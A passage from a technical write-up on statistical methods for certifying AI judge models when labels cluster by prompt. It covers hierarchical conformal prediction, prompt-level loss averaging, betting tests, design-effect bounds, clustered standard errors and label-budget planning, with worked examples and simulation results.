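If the weight at infinity exceeds α, the cutoff is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible score. HCP therefore needs at least 9 clusters for a finite cutoff at 90% coverage, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%, regardless of how many labels each cluster contains.

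The table shows how the cutoff changes if the team spreads 500 labels over fewer prompts.

| Prompts | Labels per prompt | HCP cutoff for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 451st smallest gap |
| 100 | 5 | 455th |
| 50 | 10 | 459th |
| 20 | 25 | 473rd |
| 10 | 50 | 495th |
| 5 | 100 | Infinite |

With one label per prompt, HCP is the same as ordinary split conformal prediction. The last row also applies to the five reviewers with separate sets of prompts. Pooling would still give a finite cutoff for them, but would guarantee only 75% coverage.

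Lee and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with an 80% coverage target. Observations in the same group had correlated inputs and correlated noise. Half the groups were used to train a regression model and the other half to set the cutoff. The table gives average coverage over 500 trials. The standard deviations between trials, in brackets, are calculated from the published standard errors.

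| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Width | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% (7.6 points) | 5.4 | 81.3% (3.1 points) | 3.8 |
| Pooling | 76.6% (9.4) | 4.4 | 79.5% (3.4) | 3.7 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% (6.9) | 5.7 | 96.3% (1.3) | 6.3 |
| Subsampling once | 81.8% (10.7) | 4.8 | 80.5% (5.6) | 3.9 |

HCP met the target on average in both designs, as the theorem guarantees. But with 20 groups, a typical trial was more than 7 points away from the average. Subsampling once varied the most because it ignored most of the calibration data.

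At an 80% target, the double conformal method needs at least nine observations per group, so its formula gives infinite intervals in both designs. But the reported widths are finite, so the simulation must have used a slightly different rule.

### Limiting the error on individual items

Average coverage can hide large differences between items. If a prediction set never misses on half of the items and misses 20% of the time on the other half, its average coverage is 90%, which HCP allows.

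When the calibration data include several responses to the same input, a variant called HCP² can give a stronger guarantee. For a judge, the input could be one output and the responses the scores that different people gave it. Let α_D(x) be the chance that the prediction set misses the human score for input x, given the calibration data D. HCP² guarantees

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha_D(X)^2\right] \le \alpha^2$$

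In the example with two kinds of items, the average of the squared miss rates is 0.02, twice the 0.01 that the second-moment guarantee allows at a 90% target. By Markov's inequality, ordinary average coverage allows up to a third of items to have a miss rate above 30%. The second-moment guarantee lowers that limit to a ninth.

HCP² works with pairs of responses. If two people score the same input independently, the chance that both gaps exceed a cutoff is the square of the chance that one does. The method therefore takes the smaller gap from each pair, gives every input with at least two responses the same total weight, and finds the 1 − α² quantile of the weighted gaps. If the number of responses depends on the input, the guarantee applies to the kinds of input that tend to receive at least two.

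The theorem covers only repeated responses to the same input, but the same reasoning should extend to several outputs for one prompt if they are independent draws once the prompt is fixed. At a 90% target, HCP² needs the 99% quantile, which requires at least 99 clusters. With 100 prompts, the cutoff would be the largest of the prompts' second-largest gaps, so a single bad prompt could determine it.

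In one simulation, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 inputs with two responses each and an 80% coverage target. Responses were much noisier for some inputs than others. With intervals of the same width for every input, HCP had an average miss rate of 20.2%, but its average squared miss rate was 0.111, far above the target of 0.04. HCP² widened the intervals, which lowered the average miss rate to 10.1% and the average squared miss rate to 0.041, within simulation error of the target. When the intervals could adapt to the noise, HCP's average squared miss rate was already 0.041, and HCP² changed little.

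A test on a simplified weather model gave a similar result. HCP² widened the intervals from 1.49 to 1.58 for a near-term forecast and from 10.4 to 22.0 for a more distant one. A judge whose confidence reflects how hard each item is would probably need only slightly wider intervals to get the stronger guarantee.

### Using a few labels from the new cluster

Sometimes a team already has labels from the cluster it wants to predict. Dunn and colleagues considered using only those labels, but a 90% target then requires at least ten of them. HCP uses the other clusters but ignores any labels from the new one.

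*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources. Suppose the new cluster has o labels so far. The method randomly picks a donor from the older clusters with more than o labels, removes it from the calibration data, and treats the new cluster as if it will eventually reach the donor's size. In the new cluster and in each remaining calibration cluster, the first o/2 labels (rounded down) adjust the prediction to that cluster, and the rest help to set the cutoff. Only the new cluster's missing labels count as infinite, so the weight at infinity shrinks as labels arrive.

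The guarantee is again average coverage of at least 1 − α. Unlike HCP, it requires the older clusters' sizes to be unrelated to their contents. This condition would fail if annotators skipped outputs for hard prompts in the calibration set.

Mallick and colleagues simulated 20 older groups of 21 observations each and used ten of the groups to set the HCP cutoff. At a 95% target, HCP always gave infinite intervals because the weight at infinity, 1/11, exceeded the allowed 5% miss rate. The new method gave finite intervals once the new group had 14 observations. With 20 observations in the new group, the intervals had an average width of 15.8 and 95% coverage.

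At a 90% coverage target, HCP gave finite intervals with an average width of 33.5. Given 20 observations from the new group, the new method reduced the average width to 13.6, and its coverage was 89.3%, within simulation error of the target. Much of the gain came from adjusting the prediction to the group. Without that step, the average width was 26.7.

They also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in a new area of California, using data from 20 other areas in each of 1,000 trials. With data from 20 people in the new area, their intervals averaged about $175,000 wide and had 93.8% coverage, against a target of 90%. HCP's intervals averaged $531,000 wide and had 98.3% coverage.

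For an AI judge, the new cluster could be a topic, or a reviewer with a separate set of prompts. If the reviewer is stricter, the team could use their first few labels to determine how far to shift the predicted scores. This helps less when each cluster is a prompt with five outputs, because the team would have to label most of the outputs to predict the rest.

### What studies of AI judges have used

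No published study of AI judges seems to have used any of these cluster methods, although several have suitable data. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied nine conformal methods to judges' scores on data that included all 1,600 SummEval summaries. It split each dataset in half at random 30 times without grouping the summaries by article. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combined intervals from several judges. It also split the data at random, and its proof assumes i.i.d. data. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) compared eight conformal methods for judges that assess images as well as text, also without a cluster correction.

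Applying HCP to these designs shows how much the number of articles matters. The table applies when each calibration set consists of whole articles and the new summary is of a new article.

| Study | Calibration data | Ordinary cutoff, 90% | HCP cutoff, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, SummEval | 50 articles, 16 summaries each | 721st of 800 | 735th of 800 |
| Liu, final calibration step on SummEval | 10 articles, 16 summaries each | 145th of 160 | 159th of 160 |
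| Gupta and Kumar | 15 articles, 8 summaries each | 109th of 120 | 116th of 120 |

Sheng and colleagues would lose little from the correction. Liu's last step would depend on the second-largest value. Gupta and Kumar also reported sets with a 95% target, but 15 articles are too few for that target, so HCP would return all five scores for every new summary.

A cluster correction would not fix every shortfall in these studies. On DROP, a set of reasoning problems, one method that Sheng and colleagues tested averaged only 69% coverage at a 90% target. They suggest that the small number of examples may be to blame. But split conformal prediction reaches its target on average over random row splits, whatever the sample size, so the cause must be elsewhere in the procedure, perhaps in how it fitted the intervals.

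Another solution is to define the task so that each prompt has only one label. Li and colleagues treat a query and all its candidate answers as a single item, labeled with the answer people prefer. If each query appears only once, ordinary conformal prediction needs no correction for shared prompts. Annotators who label many queries would still make the items dependent. SummEval has this problem too. Three experts rated every summary, so grouping by article would give a guarantee only about those experts' average scores.

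## Correcting the high-probability certificate

Cluster-level conformal methods give guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets, but a company that calibrates its judge once needs a bound that fails for at most 10% of calibration sets. Four methods restore that bound by treating prompts, not labels, as the independent draws. Their components have all been published, but no paper on AI judges seems to have combined them with a search for an acceptance threshold.

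All four methods work with the fixed-sequence search of Jung and colleagues, which only needs a valid test at the first bad threshold. They all assume the prompts are independent draws from the traffic the judge will be used on. If a few annotators labeled everything, the certificate covers only agreement with those annotators, unless the team also clusters by annotator.

In the calculations below, the judge accepts all five outputs for each of the 100 prompts at the loosest threshold. The 40 disagreements are distributed across the prompts as before: 78 prompts have none, 12 have one, 4 have two, 4 have three and 2 have four.

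### One label per prompt

The simplest correction is to pick one output at random for each prompt and ignore the other four. Suppose the judge accepts b(λ) of the picked outputs at threshold λ and disagrees with people on w(λ) of those b(λ). The picked outputs come from different prompts, so they are independent and w(λ) is a binomial count. The usual Clopper–Pearson bound therefore applies, with b(λ) labels and w(λ) disagreements.

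Dunn and colleagues used the same kind of subsampling for prediction sets. The guarantee is exact, and the team doesn't need to know the intraclass correlation.

The team has to pick the outputs before it checks which ones the judge accepts. If it picked at random from each prompt's accepted outputs, a prompt with one accepted output would count as much as a prompt with five, and the bound would apply to a different rate.

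In the running example, a typical draw has 8 disagreements in 100 labels. This gives an upper bound of 12.7%, so the judge fails. It would need 5 or fewer disagreements to pass. Even a judge with a true selective risk of 5% would pass only about 62% of the time.

### Redrawing until the judge passes

The number of disagreements depends on which outputs the team happens to pick. In the running example, it has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 2, and about 11% of draws have 5 or fewer. If a team redrew its labels 20 times, the judge would have a 90% chance of passing at least once.

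Redrawing labels until a draw passes makes the certificate invalid, because the guarantee only limits the chance that a single draw passes when it shouldn't. If the true risk is exactly 10% and the correlation is 0.3, a single draw passes about 6% of the time, but at least one of 20 draws passes roughly 40% of the time. With enough redraws, almost any judge would pass. For example, if a judge had exactly one disagreement on every prompt, a rate of 20%, some selections of 100 labels would contain no disagreements.

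The team can use many draws if it combines them by a rule fixed in advance. For each draw, the p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of disagreements if the true risk were 10%. Twice the average p-value is a valid p-value, however strongly the draws depend on each other. In the running example, the average over all draws is about 0.35, so the combined p-value is about 0.7, far above the 0.1 maximum for passing.

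Doubling makes the result stable but strict. If disagreements were clustered in the same pattern, the judge would pass with about 20 disagreements in the full 500 labels, whereas a single draw allows up to 5 in 100, the same rate as 25 in 500.

### Averaging the loss within each prompt

The second method uses every label. It takes the loss that Badshah and colleagues add up over labels and averages it within each prompt instead:

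$$L_j(\lambda) = \frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i=1}^{m_j} S_{ij}(\lambda)\,(E_{ij} - \alpha)$$

Here S is 1 if the judge accepts output i of prompt j, E is 1 if it disagrees with the human label, and m_j is the number of labeled outputs for the prompt, including those the judge abstains on. Each L_j lies between −α and 1 − α. The L_j are independent because the prompts are independent, no matter how strongly the labels within a prompt depend on each other. If the true mean of the L_j is at most zero, the selective risk is at most α.

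This certifies a prompt-weighted rate, the risk for someone who picks a prompt at random and then one of its outputs at random. In the earlier example where annotators skipped difficult outputs, the pooled disagreement rate was 8%, but the average loss over prompts was +0.04, which correctly reflects the true risk of 14%. The prompt-weighted rate will differ from the rate among all verdicts if some prompts produce many more outputs than others in deployment. The one-label method weights prompts the same way.

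The team then needs to test whether the mean loss is at most zero. It can use any of three standard tests for bounded quantities, which differ greatly in how many prompts they require.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses. With b prompts and an average loss L̄, the judge passes if

$$\bar L \le -\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2b}}$$

With 100 prompts, the right side is −0.107. But the average loss can't go below −0.1, so the judge would fail even if it never disagreed with anyone. A perfect record would pass with 116 prompts, and an 8% disagreement rate would need about 2,900. (A sharper version of the inequality would pass up to 21 disagreements in the running example.)

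An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance V of the losses, which is small when most prompts have no disagreements. The judge passes if

$$\bar L + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{b}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(b-1)} \le 0$$

The observed variance in the running example is 0.032. The last term alone is 0.071, which uses up most of the possible margin of 0.1, so this bound is slightly worse than Hoeffding's. With more prompts it is better than Hoeffding's, because the last term shrinks faster than the others. An 8% disagreement rate would pass with about 1,070 prompts.

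A betting test does much better. As in the tests for time order, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1, but now bets that the judge's true risk is below 10%. Each prompt multiplies the capital by 1 − νL_j, where ν is a stake between 0 and 1.11 that the team fixes in advance. If the mean loss is zero or more, no factor exceeds 1 on average, so the chance that the capital ends at 10 or more is at most 10%. The judge therefore passes if

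$$\prod_{j=1}^{b}\,(1-\nu L_j) \ge \frac{1}{\delta}$$

In the running example, a stake of 0.8 leaves the gambler with about 1.2. Even the best stake in hindsight would leave only 1.7, so the judge fails. With a stake of 0.8 and the same pattern of clustering, the judge would pass if it had at most about 28 disagreements.

The betting test also combines every possible draw of one label per prompt. Suppose the gambler bet only on the picked labels, and the team averaged the final capital over all possible draws. This average equals the product above, because each factor is linear in the loss and the picks in different prompts are independent. Averaging capital requires no correction, whereas an average of p-values must be doubled to remain valid.

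### The effective sample size in the binomial bound

The third method comes from survey statistics. Surveys often sample whole neighborhoods or households, whose members tend to resemble each other. Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed adapting the exact binomial interval to such data. For an upper bound, their version is

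$$\hat R^+ = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\ n^*\hat R + 1,\ n^* - n^*\hat R), \qquad n^* = \frac{n}{\hat D}\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_d}\right)^2$$

where D̂ is the estimated design effect and Beta⁻¹ is the quantile of the beta distribution. The two t values are 1 − δ quantiles of the t distribution, and d is the number of clusters minus the number of strata, the groups from which a survey samples separately. With 100 prompts and a single stratum, d is 99. The factor with the t values reduces the effective sample size when there are few clusters.

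In the running example, this factor lowers the effective sample size only from 227 to 225. The upper bound is 10.8%, as in the earlier shortcut, and the judge would pass with up to about 36 disagreements.

*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) made the method the US agency's standard for complex surveys. In one of its examples, a sample of 447 Black children measured for blood pressure was equivalent to about 145 independent observations. The agency suppresses a percentage if the effective sample size is below 30, and sends it for statistical review if there are fewer than 8 degrees of freedom. These cutoffs are conventions for health statistics, but under them a certificate clustered by five annotators would need review because it has only 4 degrees of freedom.

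The adaptation is approximate because the team has to estimate the design effect. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) simulated samples of 30 to 280 people in clusters of up to seven. When the researchers estimated the design effect in the simplest way, all the intervals they tested contained the true proportion less often than intended. They attributed this mainly to uncertainty about the effective sample size.

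Franco and colleagues improved coverage by assuming one intraclass correlation for all strata, which makes the estimate less variable. This worked better than the t-based adjustment. It would not help in the running example, which has one stratum and clusters of equal size, because the two estimates are nearly the same in that case. It might help a team that sampled separately from several topics.

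Their intervals were two-sided, while a certificate needs only an upper bound. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) notes that one-sided bounds can be even harder to get right, because the distribution of a sample proportion is skewed. In a two-sided interval, an error at one end can partly offset an error at the other.

### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

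The fourth method estimates a standard error from the prompts and adds a multiple of it to the observed rate. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for any evaluation with related questions. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, they were 3.05 times the ordinary ones. If prompt j has m_j accepted labels and x_j disagreements, Miller's formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{b}(x_j - m_j\hat R)^2, \qquad \hat R^+ = \hat R + t_{b-1}\,\mathrm{SE}$$

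In the running example, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, as before. The 90% quantile of the t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom is 1.29, which gives an upper bound of 10.3%. The judge narrowly fails, but would pass with 38 disagreements.

The bootstrap gives a similar result without the formula. The team resamples whole prompts, as Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled source records, recalculates the disagreement rate each time, and uses the 90th percentile of those rates as the upper bound, here about 10.4%. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average.

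Recent work on AI judges uses the bootstrap for more complicated statistics. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, resampled 5,000 prompts 1,000 times to get intervals for how well a judge picks the best of several answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used 10,000 resamples to test whether clearer scoring instructions bring judges closer to people. Their SummEval sample had 400 summaries of only 25 articles, and they set aside five articles for development, so the intervals depend on 20 articles. Neither paper uses the bootstrap to certify a threshold.

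Both versions of this method tend to give bounds that are too low in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested intervals based on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent draws approximately normal. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In simulations with clustered questions and at most 100 data points, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave the right coverage, and the coverage of ordinary bootstrap intervals was also too low.

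The running example has 500 labels but only 100 independent prompts. A standard correction for skewness suggests that, at a true risk of 10%, the clustered bound would fail about 13% of the time instead of 10%. When a sample happens to contain few bad prompts, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both too low, so the bound is more likely to fall below the true risk. The effective-sample-size bound is less affected because the design effect is the clustered variance divided by the binomial variance, which is also too low in such samples. By the same calculation, this bound would fail close to 10% of the time.

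At strict thresholds, the judge may accept only a few labels and disagree on none. The standard error and the upper bound are then both zero, even with only three labels. In this case, the team should use the Clopper–Pearson bound on one label per prompt.

The same paper recommends a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model described earlier. It was the only method in the clustered simulations with the right coverage at all sample sizes. However, the simulated data came from the same model and prior that the method assumed, which makes correct average coverage almost automatic. In further tests with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally covered no worse than the normal ones. That is encouraging, but it does not guarantee a 10% failure rate at the risk a team cares about.

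With very few clusters, bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) evaluated a model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school math questions from templates. A nominal 95% bootstrap interval over templates contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 code repositories, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one.

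Qiu found that data from outside the sample could largely solve the problem. Widening ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated from earlier results brought coverage on the concentrated samples to between 93% and 98%. A team with few prompts could similarly use the correlation from an earlier calibration set for the same judge and a similar task. Widening did not work for every statistic. For the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

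### What the exact methods cost

The judge fails under all four methods. To pass, it would have to abstain more often, and how much more depends on how quickly disagreements fall as the threshold tightens. Suppose that accepting a share a of the outputs leaves 40a³ disagreements, which gives 29 at a 90% acceptance rate and 20 at 80%, and that the correlation stays at 0.3. The table gives the highest acceptance rate at which the judge would typically pass under each method, and the number of prompts each method would need to certify the judge at an 8% disagreement rate with full acceptance.

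| Method | Guarantee | Upper bound in the example | Prompts needed at 8% | Acceptance rate with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound on all labels | Invalid | 9.8% | about 80 | 100% |
| One label per prompt | Exact | 12.7% | about 410 | about 80% |
| Prompt averages, Hoeffding | Exact | 18.7% | about 2,900 | Never passes |
| Prompt averages, Bernstein | Exact | 19.5% | about 1,070 | Never passes |
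| Prompt averages, betting | Exact | 12.6% | about 440 | about 80% |
| Effective sample size | Approximate | 10.8% | about 180 | about 95% |
| Clustered standard error | Approximate | 10.3% | about 130 | about 98% |

The bound and acceptance rate for the betting test are calculated with a stake of 0.8, and the number of prompts with a stake of 0.5, which is better for a judge close to the limit. A team would have to choose its stake before seeing the disagreements.

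Using all 500 labels in the betting test gains almost nothing over using 100. The extra labels make the average more precise, but the test has to remain valid for any distribution of losses, however strongly they cluster. The one-label method produces a binomial count, so it can use the exact binomial distribution. The betting test has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on a random draw.

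Approximate methods have a much higher acceptance rate than exact ones, partly because their guarantee is less reliable. The clustered standard error accepts the most, but it also fails more than the permitted 10% of the time. For a team that can't tolerate the lower acceptance rate of an exact method, the effective-sample-size bound looks like the best compromise with 100 prompts. With several hundred, the one-label method becomes practical.

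The exact methods also limit where the threshold search can start. With a stake of 0.8, the betting test can't pass below an acceptance rate of about 29%, even with no disagreements. The one-label method needs the usual minimum of 22 accepted labels. The team should therefore choose a starting threshold loose enough to meet these minimums before looking at the disagreements.

### Spending 500 labels

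A team that hasn't collected its labels yet can avoid much of this loss. If every label costs the same, it should collect one label for each of 500 prompts. The next table shows the alternatives, using the effective-sample-size bound at an observed disagreement rate of 8% and omitting the small t correction.

| Prompts × outputs | Effective labels, correlation 0.05 | Upper bound | Effective labels, correlation 0.3 | Upper bound |
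|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 9.8% | 500 | 9.8% |
| 250 × 2 | 476 | 9.8% | 385 | 10.1% |
| 100 × 5 | 417 | just under 10% | 227 | 10.8% |
| 50 × 10 | 345 | 10.2% | 135 | 11.9% |
| 25 × 20 | 256 | 10.6% | 75 | 13.6% |

With one output per prompt, the binomial bound on all 500 labels is exact and the judge passes, with no need to estimate a correlation. At a correlation of 0.05, five outputs per prompt leave just enough information for the judge to pass. At a correlation of 0.3, the judge does not pass even with two outputs per prompt.

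Qiu's results show the same effect in real evaluation data. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 questions came from 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so going from five to ten questions per template would have lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

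Under the simple design effect, moving from 100 templates to ten should multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but the measured factor on held-out questions was 3.52. The measured factor was larger because the 100-template design used a large share of the existing templates, which made its score unusually stable. With a correction for the limited pool, Qiu predicted 3.49. A team needs this correction only if it wants to certify a judge for a fixed list of prompts and labels a large part of that list.

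Often the first label for a prompt costs more than the next. The annotator may have to read a long article, or the team may have to pay an expert to write the prompt. Let c be the extra cost of a new prompt, measured in the cost of one further output. A design with b prompts and m outputs each then costs b(c + m). For a fixed budget, the variance of the disagreement rate is proportional to

$$\frac{(c+m)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m}$$

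which is smallest at

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

This is a standard result in survey sampling. The best number of outputs per prompt falls as clustering gets stronger and rises as prompts get more expensive. If the formula gives less than 1, the team should collect one output per prompt.

Suppose the first label for a prompt costs five units and each further label for that prompt costs one, so c is 4. The 500 labels in the running example then cost 900 units. The best number of outputs per prompt is about nine at a correlation of 0.05 and three at 0.3. The following designs all cost at most 900 units.

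| Outputs per prompt | Prompts | Labels | Effective labels, correlation 0.05 | Effective labels, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 3 | 128 | 384 | 349 | 240 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 417 | 227 |
| 9 | 69 | 621 | 444 | 183 |

Five outputs per prompt is within about 6% of the best design at either correlation, so it is a reasonable choice when the team doesn't know which applies. At a correlation of 0.3, though, no design in the table is enough to certify a judge with an 8% disagreement rate, because that takes slightly more than 400 effective labels. The team would need about 220 prompts with three outputs each, which is 70% over budget.

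The formula applies to methods that benefit from extra outputs. The one-label method doesn't, so its best design is 180 prompts with one output each. At an observed rate of 8%, its exact upper bound would be 11.2%. With three outputs per prompt, the effective-sample-size bound would be about 10.7% at a correlation of 0.3. The exact guarantee therefore raises the bound by about half a percentage point here, but it removes the risk of planning with the wrong correlation.

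A team that prefers several outputs per prompt needs to estimate the correlation before it commits its budget, by labeling several outputs for some prompts in a pilot. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. On GSM-Symbolic, pilots with six questions predicted the change in standard deviation with errors ranging from 38% too low to 20% too high, while pilots with 15 stayed within about 16%. Qiu also warns that the correlation is specific to each pair of model and benchmark, so a new judge may need a new pilot.

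The pilot should measure disagreements between the judge and the reference, not their scores. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A team that planned with a correlation near 0.8 would collect only one output per prompt at the costs in the last example. But the correlation between disagreements could be much lower. The judge and the reference often agree that all the answers to a prompt are good or bad, which raises the correlation between scores without producing disagreements.
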